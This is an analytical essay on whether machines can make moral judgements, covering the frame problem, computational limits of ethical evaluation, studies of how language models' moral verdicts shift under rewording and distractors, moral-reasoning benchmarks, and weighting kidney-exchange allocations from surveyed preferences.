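Horgan and Timmons apply the frame problem to ethics in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?* (2009). They present it as a stubborn difficulty for the theory that the mind works by manipulating representations according to programmable rules. They think it supports the view that exceptionless principles cannot fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without them. If people do not use rules to find the relevant facts, there is less reason to expect their grasp of morality to consist of rules.

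People can find relevant facts, often within a second, using a brain of limited size and speed. The frame problem is therefore an objection to searching through separately stored facts, not to every physical system. Language models use a different method. In the usual design, the model compares each word of a text with all the earlier ones, and its training determines how much each comparison matters. A text of 10,000 words has about 50 million such pairs, which a modern computer can easily process.

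A model can compare two phrases without recognising that one is morally relevant to the other, and only tests of moral sensitivity can show whether it recognises this. The model also depends on whoever describes the case to include the relevant facts, so that person has to solve part of the frame problem.

### Counting the combinations

The invented formula for lies has three yes-or-no features, which allow eight cases. Thirty such features would allow 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824 cases. Even if each of the Moral Machine's 39.61 million decisions had been about a different case, they would have covered less than 4% of that total.

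Nobody could therefore train a machine by collecting a verdict on every case, but training a model that adds up weights only requires estimating one weight for each feature and one for each interaction the model allows.

| Interactions allowed among 30 features | Weights |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Pairs | 465 |
| Up to three features | 4,525 |
| Up to four features | 31,930 |
| Up to five features | 174,436 |
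| All | 1,073,741,823 |

Including the constant at the start of the formula, the last model has as many adjustable parameters as there are cases. It could reproduce any set of verdicts, so it could not predict the verdict on one case even from the verdicts on all the others.

The force of the objection depends on how many features interact at once in real moral judgements. If interactions seldom involve more than three features, researchers need a few thousand weights, which they could estimate from a large survey. If they often involve ten, the task looks infeasible, because thirty features can form 30,045,015 different groups of ten. Researchers could test this by fitting models that allow interactions among more and more features to the same verdicts, and checking when the predictions for held-out cases stop improving.

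The evidence so far is thin. Dubljević and colleagues found interactions between pairs of components, but an experiment with three components cannot detect interactions among more than three. Delphi did well when trained on a tiny fraction of its moral examples, which suggests that most verdicts on the Norm Bank's descriptions follow fairly simple patterns. However, those descriptions are short, which leaves little room for complicated patterns. Dancy's examples of the holism of reasons do not require interactions among many facts either, since a single further fact, such as that the lender is a thief, can change a reason's effect.

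An interaction among many features would not by itself prevent a model from learning. Suppose thirty guests appear in a photograph, and posting it is acceptable only if all of them agree. This rule involves an interaction of thirty features, but it needs only one weight and can be stated in a sentence. A model that had learned about consent from other cases might need very few examples to learn it. To show that learning must fail, a critic would have to identify interactions among many features that follow no pattern a learner could use.

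People cannot learn case by case either. Someone who judged a new case every minute, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would get through about 28 million, less than 3% of the total. Anyone who judges a new case has to assume that it resembles old ones in the relevant respects.

That assumption can be wrong, and this possibility is all that remains of the argument from numbers. Stenseke connects it with the "no free lunch" theorems about machine learning. For every possible world in which a learner gets the next case right, there is another with the same past cases in which it gets the next one wrong. Averaged over all possible worlds, no method of learning is better than any other. The theorems therefore show that success on past cases cannot by itself guarantee success on the next one. They do not show that learning fails in our world, because the average includes worlds in which verdicts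 are random.

### What an ideal evaluation would cost

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. At Stenseke's salad bar, a customer who takes everything that tastes good by itself needs one step per ingredient, so a thousand ingredients take a thousand steps. To find the best combination, when any mixture may taste quite unlike its parts, she has to consider them all, and every new ingredient doubles the work. Computer scientists call the first problem tractable and the second intractable. Thirty ingredients would take her 34 years at one salad a second. At a billion a second, fifty would take 13 days and sixty would take 37 years. (Stenseke's preprint gives 37 billion years for sixty, which is the time at one salad a second.)

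Proofs that a problem is intractable usually assume that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody has proved this, though almost all computer scientists believe it.

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, applied this kind of analysis to hedonism, consequentialism and deontology. For each theory, Reynolds defined a condition that an action has to satisfy and calculated how long the condition takes to test. Hedonism was less complex than the other two, which belonged to equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, write that the testing time for those two grew exponentially in the worst case. They contrast this with a 2020 analysis of action plans by Lindner and colleagues, in which two deontological tests took time proportional to the size of the problem,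 while the utilitarian test was intractable.

Both results can be true, although Stenseke and Balkenius call them conflicting, because a theory has a computational complexity only once someone turns it into a definite task. Stenseke's later survey defines many such tasks.

| Task | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of several acts whose outcomes are known | Work grows in proportion to the number of acts |
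| Choose the best plan made up of any of these acts | Work doubles with each added act, and grows faster still if their order matters |
| Calculate the probability of an outcome from a network of causes | Intractable in general, even approximately |
| Check acts against the known preferences of everyone affected | Acts × preferences × people |
| Find the stable set of strategies that is best for everyone together | Intractable, even approximately |
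| Plan without a time limit on incomplete information | No procedure can do it in general |

For the third task, Stenseke turns the trolley problem into a network of eight variables, including whether it is raining, whether it is a public holiday and whether the railway staff are stressed. A program can calculate the probabilities quickly if the causes form a single chain, but no known method is quick for every network.

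The fourth task is a version of the Golden Rule. In its simplest form, I ask only whether I would accept the act if someone did it to me. A judge who reasoned this way could never send anyone to prison, because he would not want to go there himself. Considering everyone else's preferences takes little extra calculation, but the judge then has to know those preferences. Stenseke finds the same difficulty with ordinary rules. A machine can follow "in situation X, do Y" in one step, but only if someone has established that the situation is X and that Y is always right in X.

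Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much computation such rules can save. Their programs repeatedly faced ten simulated situations, in which each act had an outcome worth between −40 and +40. One program tried every act, then compared all the recorded outcomes before each later choice. Another tried and compared the acts only once for each situation and stored the best one as a rule. It achieved equally good outcomes with a twentieth of the computation. This worked only because the same situations recurred with the same outcomes. In a contingent situation, an unforeseen detail may make the stored act the wrong one.

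The usual reply to these results is that people cannot carry out an ideal evaluation either. In *Option Ranges*, Chappell argues that any set of options is indefinitely large, since between any two there are others, such as leaving at a slightly different time, and so nobody can identify the act with the best consequences. Pollock, a philosopher who studied how autonomous machines such as planetary rovers should plan, also considered the search for the best plan hopeless in the real world. He concluded that the theory of rational choice should stop requiring agents to find the best plan, and proposed that they improve their existing plans piece by piece.

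The reply is even stronger if the aim is to match people's verdicts. Most people can judge the lever case within a minute, so unless brains can do something that no computer could, there must be a manageable procedure that gives the same verdicts. A proof that ideal evaluation is intractable is therefore no evidence against a model that only tries to predict those verdicts. Researchers might still be unable to find such a procedure, because learning a procedure from examples can be much harder than running it.

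Intractability matters for a machine that is supposed to judge well, because its developers cannot guarantee that it will choose the best act. Often they cannot even say how far its choice falls short, because they would need to know the best act to compare the two. For some of the tasks in the table, even guaranteeing a result close to the best is intractable.

### Breadth against depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, begin where this reply ends. If every judge has limited resources, they ask, how should a judge divide them? Their answer has two dimensions. Breadth is the number of parties that the judge considers separately plus the number of connections between them. Depth is the number of steps for which the judge traces the consequences. In their simplified model, a judgement with breadth *b* and depth *H* costs

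αb + βbHᵖ

The first term is the computation needed to represent the parties, and the second is the computation needed to trace what happens to them. The other letters are constants. If they all equal 1, the total is b(1 + H), and a judge limited to 120 units of computation can trace 11 steps at a breadth of 10, 5 at a breadth of 20, or 2 at a breadth of 40.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a go-between who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the go-between. Sanctions immediately make people less polarised, but they also cause resentment, which spreads slowly through those people's contacts. The table shows the total value of each choice; numbers closer to zero are better.

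| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the go-between too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three, because this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. Over ten steps, the go-between's resentment reaches everyone, and the narrower sanction is better. Too little breadth also leads to this mistake. If the moderator treats the go-between and the extremists as one group, she has to sanction all of them or none, however far ahead she looks.

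Kanwal and colleagues use the two dimensions to reinterpret moral theories as ways of saving effort. Utilitarians consider many parties and add up their welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone affected could reasonably object, consider few parties but examine each objection in depth. Virtuous people rely on trained responses and do not trace consequences when they act. People with the same values may therefore disagree because they divide their effort differently.

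The trade-off is less inevitable than Kanwal and colleagues suggest. It follows from their assumptions about how much computation a judgement requires, which fit a judge who works through the consequences step by step. The virtuous person they describe avoids most of this computation by learning beforehand. They also say that they favour no particular ethical theory, yet they measure every strategy by the total welfare it produces over time. A Kantian would not agree that keeping a promise is a way to approximate maximum welfare with less computation.

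For contingent situations, the model's most serious gap is that its formula leaves out the computation needed to decide what to represent, which is the frame problem again. The moderator needs to know that the go-between is worth distinguishing from the extremists before she can decide where to direct her effort.

Even so, the framework makes it hard to favour people over machines on the grounds of limited resources, because a machine with more resources could consider more parties and trace the consequences further. Kanwal and colleagues therefore advise against simply imitating human judgements, since this may reproduce human limits. A machine that accounted for consequences people overlook would sometimes reach different judgements for good reasons.

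### Problems that no procedure can solve

An intractable problem takes too long to solve, but an undecidable one has no general solution however long a machine runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Passamonti uses it to argue that machines cannot be moral. Suppose someone had a checker that could solve the halting problem. They could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

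No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do harm, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Adding a final instruction to give a patient a lethal dose of a drug turns any harmless program into one that harms the patient if and only if the original program stops. Checking the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether the original stops. Stenseke draws on a more general result, Rice's theorem, which implies that for almost any question about what programs compute, no procedure can answer it for every program.

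These results cover every possible procedure, as the strong objection requires, but they hold only when neither the programs nor the time is limited. A tester can find out whether a program will give the lethal dose within its next million steps by simulating those steps. The planning problem in Stenseke's survey also becomes decidable with a time limit, although it remains intractable.

Descriptions of real situations are limited too. There are only finitely many descriptions of up to 1,000 words, so if each has a right verdict, a table could in principle list them all. Nobody could write this table, but looking up an answer in it would be a procedure, so the right verdicts on such descriptions are not undecidable in Turing's sense, however hard they are to find. To make the halting problem relevant, Passamonti would have to show that a machine must solve some unlimited problem before it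 can judge a limited situation. People do not have to do this; a nurse, for example, can rightly start an infusion pump without a proof that its software will never fail.

The theorems provide no evidence that people reach correct verdicts no procedure could reach. A critic who replies that human judgement is not computation would need such evidence.

Undecidability limits what developers can guarantee. No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. Developers can approve only the programs that a test proves harmless, but they will then reject some harmless ones too. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for a large neural network, especially when "harm" has no precise definition, so its developers have to rely mainly on trying it out on sample cases.

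## Tests with reworded, cluttered and unfamiliar cases

Developers who have to test a model on sample cases can choose difficult ones. If the critics are right about contingent situations, a language model should do worse than its benchmark scores suggest when a case is reworded, contains irrelevant detail or is unlike those in the training data. Researchers have run all three kinds of test on models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced those and may not have the failures described here.

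### One quarrel, twelve versions

Readers of the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole judge other people's quarrels. They can blame the person who wrote the post, the other party, both or neither, or say that they need more information. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models the same five options for 2,939 posts. The researchers used posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

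Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that was not one of the four, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three changed something trivial, for example adding a sentence about the weather. Six added a remark that might sway a judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last two removed the forum's language and retold the story either in the narrator's own voice or in the third person, as something that happened to "the main person". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call these two point-of-view changes. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

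The models judged each original post three times and each rewritten post once, which gave 129,156 verdicts on rewritten posts. The first column of figures shows how often a model's three verdicts on the same original differed. The other columns show how often its verdict on a rewritten post differed from its usual verdict on the original.

| Model | Contradicted itself | Trivial changes | Persuasive remarks | Point of view |
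|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The trivial changes probably did flip some verdicts, though not many. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the changes had no more effect than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since 7.5% is below 8.3%, but the two figures measure different things. If a model gives its usual verdict on a post 97% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time, its three attempts all agree with probability 0.97³ + 0.03³ = 0.913, so the first column would show 8.7%. A single new attempt would differ from the usual verdict only 3% of the time.

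The point-of-view changes flipped 24.3% of verdicts, and 37.9% of the posts kept their verdicts under the trivial changes but flipped with the point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the models treat the narrator's perspective as morally relevant. Much of this result may simply come from the new answer options in both versions, in which "You're the Asshole" became "at fault". The original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person version does not change the point of view, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Someone who forgets to shut a gate is at fault when the neighbour's dog gets out, but hardly anyone would call her an asshole. A model can therefore answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. Researchers would have to keep the options the same to measure the effect of the point of view alone.

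For someone who wants advice, the cause of the flips may matter less than the fact that they happen. She will describe her quarrel in whatever words come to mind, and nobody fixes those in advance either. Of all the flips that the eleven kinds of rewriting produced, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame. They were most common where a model had first blamed nobody or everybody, and rarest where it had blamed the other party. (The rates that the paper gives for the separate verdicts are too high to fit its overall rate of 12.4%, so only their order is safe to use.)

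The persuasive remarks sometimes backfired. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models returned a verdict that nobody was at fault. When his question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the same three returned verdicts against him, with explanations that described him as paternalistic or judgmental. Across all posts, claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, while reports that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3. Some of these changes in verdict may be reasonable, since a man's admission that he has reacted badly before is evidence a good judge might take into account.

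Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while leaving the posts as they were. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, which a model receives before the user's text, changed 22.5%. They conclude that such choices affect verdicts more than any change to how the story is told. The comparison is not quite fair, because they drew the posts for this test in equal numbers from four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and that kind of verdict is the most stable. A sample with so many borderline cases would produce more changed verdicts whatever the researchers altered.

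The rate was highest, at 55%, when the models received a post with no instructions. Another language model had to sort their free-form advice into the five verdicts, and it agreed with each of two human annotators only about half the time.

Longer reasoning made the models' verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three sets of instructions in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning on and 67.8% with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, and its non-reasoning counterpart in 58.6%.

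### Stories that should not matter

People usually have to judge real situations while irrelevant things are going on around them. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, imitated this with 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant "moral distractors", half of them short stories and half images. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station, and in a neutral one you untangle your hair after a party. The researchers put a distractor before a moral question and joined the two with the word "Later".

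One set of questions offered a choice between two actions. In 687 of the questions, one action was clearly better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the action that follows the relevant moral rule.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
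| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues' main claim, that distractors can shift moral judgements by over 30%, comes from the first row. Llama 3.2, a very small model, lost about 30 points, but it also lost about 20 after neutral stories, so most of the effect came from having any story in the prompt. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the test, lost about one point. Images had much weaker effects than stories on the two small models that could process them.

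Shaw and colleagues expected unpleasant stories to make models judge other people more harshly, as a bad mood might. They tested this on 500 acts from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data. As expected, Qwen3's average probability for "It's wrong" rose from 11.9% to 33.1% after an unpleasant story and only to 16.9% after a neutral one. But GPT-4.1's average rose more after neutral stories (from 29.0% to 35.5%) than after unpleasant ones (to 32.8%).

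On 250 Reddit posts, the average probability Qwen3 gave to blaming the narrator alone fell from 48.5% to 22.1% after a neutral story and to 12.4% after an unpleasant one. The 36-point shift after the unpleasant story is larger than Llama's, and a bad mood is unlikely to explain it.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to the stories. Letting Qwen3 reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, after a story about a roommate who did not value cleanliness, Qwen3 reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. The researchers had asked which action Qwen3 would choose, and it was predicting what a person in that mood would be likely to do. Mood is relevant to that prediction, even if it is irrelevant to which action is right. Shaw and colleagues say that what counts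 as morally irrelevant depends on the context.

### Whether people are any steadier

These results count against algorithms in particular only if people judge more consistently. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful around pleasant smells in a shopping mall and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, and others that linked disgusting smells to disapproval of gay marriage. Critics have questioned whether such experiments are sound, and the mall and lawnmower experiments measured helpfulness rather than moral judgement.

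Cecchini and colleagues' comparison of filmed and written traffic stories is more relevant, because the format reversed the effect that obeying the rules had on professional ethicists' ratings. The way a case is presented can therefore change experts' verdicts considerably. However, one group watched the stories and another read them, so the experiment does not show how many individuals would have changed their minds. Many could do so even if the group's average stayed the same, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

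Neither van Nuenen and Sachdeva nor Shaw and colleagues gave their altered cases to people. A fair comparison would require showing people two versions of a post several weeks apart and counting how often their verdicts changed. Some people would also need to see the same version twice, since they might be inconsistent even then. Without such figures, we cannot tell whether a flip rate of 24.3% is worse than a human adviser's.

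### New stories from a template

Even a post that is absent from a model's training data may resemble thousands of posts in it. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate any number of new dilemmas. Its benchmark, OffTheRails, starts from a diagram of causes and effects. Each story has eight versions, because three things vary: whether the harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it depends on the agent's choice or would happen anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

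GPT-4 fills in the people, actions and outcomes. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will improve its facilities but temporarily deprive residents of it. In another version, the city has ordered construction there, so residents will temporarily lose the park whatever Noor does. In a third, Noor fails to stop a colleague from renovating the park.

The benchmark has 400 items, built from 50 stories. Fränken and colleagues gave 80 of the items to 100 people, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. People rated the action as less acceptable when the harm was a means (by 0.09 points) and when it was avoidable (by 0.24 points), and both models showed the same tendencies. People also rated causing harm as slightly more acceptable than failing to prevent it, by 0.08 points, although the researchers had predicted the opposite from earlier studies. They suggest that the stories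 may be too varied, or leave too much open, to produce strong effects. For example, readers might assume that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not.

The models could evidently apply some familiar distinctions to unpublished stories, which they could not have done just by remembering old dilemmas. But only the details of the stories are new. The distinctions come from decades of work on trolley cases, and the text states them outright, with phrases such as "as a means to" and "would still happen". The reader therefore does not have to work out the tree that represents the actions in Mikhail's grammar.

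When Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 to build the tree, it could not reliably keep the means and side-effect versions apart if it wrote them together, so they requested each one separately. GPT-4 also had an unusual advantage in the test because it was judging stories it had written.

### Finding what matters

Nobody supplies such phrases in a real situation. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) set out to test moral sensitivity in cases without them, and to separate competence from imitation. They point out that a system could perfectly predict how people answer mathematical questions, mistakes included, without being competent at mathematics.

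Kilov and colleagues therefore asked for more than a verdict. For each case, six models and a group of lay people had to:

- list the features that matter morally
- divide 100 points of importance among them
- explain why each one matters
- reach an overall judgement
- say what further information would help

Other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues used the choices of about 590 assessors in each of two experiments to estimate a coefficient for every model, with lay people fixed at 0. The logistic function turns a coefficient into the probability that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to a lay person's. For example, GPT-4o's coefficient of 0.33 for finding relevant features gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.33) = 0.58.

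The table gives the coefficients for finding relevant features, with the corresponding probabilities in brackets. A dash means that the model did not differ significantly from lay people.

| Model | 12 published cases | 12 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
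| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |

The first experiment used cases from four published collections, whose authors had already decided which facts to include. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four of them.

In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words that might give the answer away, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them, with coefficients of −0.34 and −0.17. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini did better than lay people at identifying missing information.

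Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem of Ada's remark about crowds. It is also a small-scale test of whether language models escape the frame problem, and on these cases some of them were worse than people at finding the relevant facts. The deficits are modest, since even Claude's answers would win about two comparisons in five. However, a model reading one short story has far less to search through than Tom, who has to connect a conversation in the spring with a party in autumn.

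The cause of the decline is also uncertain, because the new cases were unpublished and nobody had marked what was relevant in them. The models may have done worse because they could no longer draw on cases they had seen in training, or because they could not separate relevant from irrelevant facts. Researchers could test these explanations by adding clutter to published cases and by writing new cases in which the relevant facts stand out. The assessors also differed, with most coming from the United States or Canada in the first experiment and from the United Kingdom in the second.

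Several lay people answered each case, and Kilov and colleagues compared the best of their answers with each model's first answer. This put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments, so it does not easily explain why they did worse in the second. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in the second experiment, because the researchers used it to rewrite the new cases.

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that twelve cases about personal relationships do not cover all of morality, and that assessors may have responded to style. They suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, so that both have the same style.

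The second experiment also included answers from nine professional philosophers, whom Kilov and colleagues expected to outperform lay people. The philosophers did not do significantly better on any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in philosophy does not help people notice what matters in everyday cases, or the assessors may have been unable to recognise a better answer. On average, 73% of assessors agreed with the majority in a comparison, compared with about 64% if eight or nine people chose at random. If assessors cannot tell a philosopher's list of relevant facts from a lay person's, their low opinion of Claude's list is weaker evidence that Claude missed something.

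### What most tests leave out

Most tests of language models do even less. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All three also worked on the experiments with lay people and philosophers, so the survey does not independently confirm the concern behind those experiments, but its counts are informative.

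| What the papers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a standard, such as people's answers | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 |
| Tested whether a model can tell that it needs more facts | 3 |
| Gave the model a raw stream of information | 1 |

Anyone can run the same fixed cases on another model and compare the results. But newer models may have seen the cases in training, and whoever wrote them has usually decided which details are relevant. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found only one study that left that decision to the model, a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which a model had to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information as it moved through an interactive scenario. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so it does not include later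 tests.

The lack of tests of whether models ask questions is a serious problem, because a description may omit the most important fact. If Tom does not mention Ada's panic, a model cannot discover it by reading his message more carefully, but it could ask him how she feels about crowds. Snoswell and colleagues name ClarifyDelphi, a 2023 system that asks clarifying questions about moral situations, as the clearest example of research on this ability.

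Both studies of Reddit posts let models ask for more information, and the models almost never did. Shaw and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 gave this answer an average probability of 0.00%, with or without a distractor, although each post tells only one side of a quarrel. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, such requests made up 2.0% of answers on unaltered posts when the instructions were in the system message and 0.2% when the models had to give an explanation first.

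The test format is probably part of the reason. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a post without instructions, the share of responses classified as giving no verdict rose to 21%. That figure is too high because the model that classified the responses put advice in this category much more readily than the human annotators did. Still, a model that always gives a verdict when it has to choose from a list might be more cautious in conversation. A test that let the model ask a question, receive an answer and then judge would measure this better than a list with "more information" as the last option.

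### Marking the reasoning

A model can pass a test that grades only verdicts by imitation. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades the reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which a model either advises somebody or has to act by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, with at least 20 for each. The largest group of criteria, about 39%, concerns identifying the relevant considerations.

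Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. Positive weights are for things that good reasoning should include, and negative ones are for things it should avoid. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, while one that does the reverse scores 0. Here is how an invented response to Tom might do on four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? | Points |
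|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that Ada panics in crowds | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weighs her panic against the pleasure of a surprise | +2 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a smaller party | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends ignoring her fear | −2 | No | 2 |

The response earns 6 of 8 possible points, a score of 75, and could have earned the same score whether it told Tom to go ahead or to cancel. Chiu and colleagues tested this by asking experts to argue well for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. For disputed cases, this kind of scoring is considerably better than comparing a verdict with the majority's.

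Because longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, the benchmark also has a stricter score that adjusts for length. It multiplies the ordinary score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of the model's responses in characters, so a model that averages 2,000 characters gets half its ordinary score. Chiu and colleagues justify this adjustment because people often have to decide quickly. But it penalises all extra text, including text that deals with a complication in the case.

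Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, checks whether a response meets each criterion. Its F1 score against an expert's marks was about 76 out of 100 in the category where it did worst, so it makes a fair number of mistakes. Many of these will cancel out over 20 or more criteria if they are random, but not if the model tends to favour a certain style of reasoning.

Chiu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about the dilemmas. This suggests that, at least in models of that generation, moral reasoning does not automatically improve as models get better at other things.

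A high score would show that a model can produce good reasons, but not that those reasons led to its verdict. Chiu and colleagues try to get closer to how a model reaches its verdict by grading the text in which it reasons before answering, though some companies release only a summary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the explanations in their study as rationalisations of the verdicts, because the moral vocabulary and confidence shifted when the instructions changed. Changing a fact that the model cites could test for this. If it advises Tom against the party because Ada panics in crowds, it should change its advice when the description is altered so that she loves them.

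An expert wrote each list of criteria beforehand, and a second expert reviewed it and could add to it, which makes omissions less likely. But if a model's answer included an important fact that both experts had missed, it would get no credit for that fact, and under the stricter score it would lose points for the extra words.

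## Real decisions: kidney allocation and clinical ethics

Transplant programmes have to choose between patients, and hospital ethics committees have to advise on whether to treat someone who refuses. Two teams of researchers have built models of moral judgement, one for each kind of decision. Neither model had been used on patients when its results were published. One team ran its model in simulations, and the other tested its model on textbook cases.

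### Priorities between kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a willing but medically incompatible donor. In a kidney exchange, these patients trade donors. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the trades, because there are too many combinations to search by hand. Most exchanges give some matches more weight than others, and a committee usually sets the weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) shows how to derive them from people's moral judgements instead.

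Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people to name four characteristics that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The features therefore came from participants, whereas researchers had chosen them for most earlier models. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour, and general health had 44. Having dependants had only 18, so the researchers dropped it. More participants might have chosen dependants from a list, because answers to an open question depend on what comes to mind as well as on what people care about.

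The researchers then gave each of the three remaining features two possible values, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every profile a score. The probability that a participant prefers the first patient in a pair is

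first score / (first score + second score)

This is equivalent to the logistic model of the Moral Machine choices, with the logarithm of the score as the utility. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Patient | Separate score | Score from three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.291 |
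| 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column comes from a simpler version of the model, which multiplies the score by 0.291 for cancer, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.089 for being 70. The published table appears to have these scores in the wrong rows, and multiplying the factors shows where they belong. The two versions' predictions of how often one patient will be preferred to another never differ by more than about four percentage points. Interactions between features therefore mattered little in these choices, though three features with two values each allow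 few interactions.

Suppose Carl has blood type A and a donor with type B, so his donor cannot give him a kidney. Dora and Emil both have type B, and each has a donor with type A. Carl can trade with only one of them, and the other has to keep waiting. Both are otherwise healthy. Dora is 30 and drank heavily before her diagnosis, so her score is 0.103. Emil is 70 and rarely drank, so his is 0.070. The model predicts that a participant would choose Dora with probability 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) = 0.60.

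The matching algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, which is two in this case. Among the sets of trades that reach this number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. Carl gets a kidney either way, and Dora scores higher than Emil, so she gets the other. The algorithm would pick her every time, although four in ten participants would have chosen Emil. It never accepts fewer transplants for a higher total score, because the researchers had not asked anyone whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

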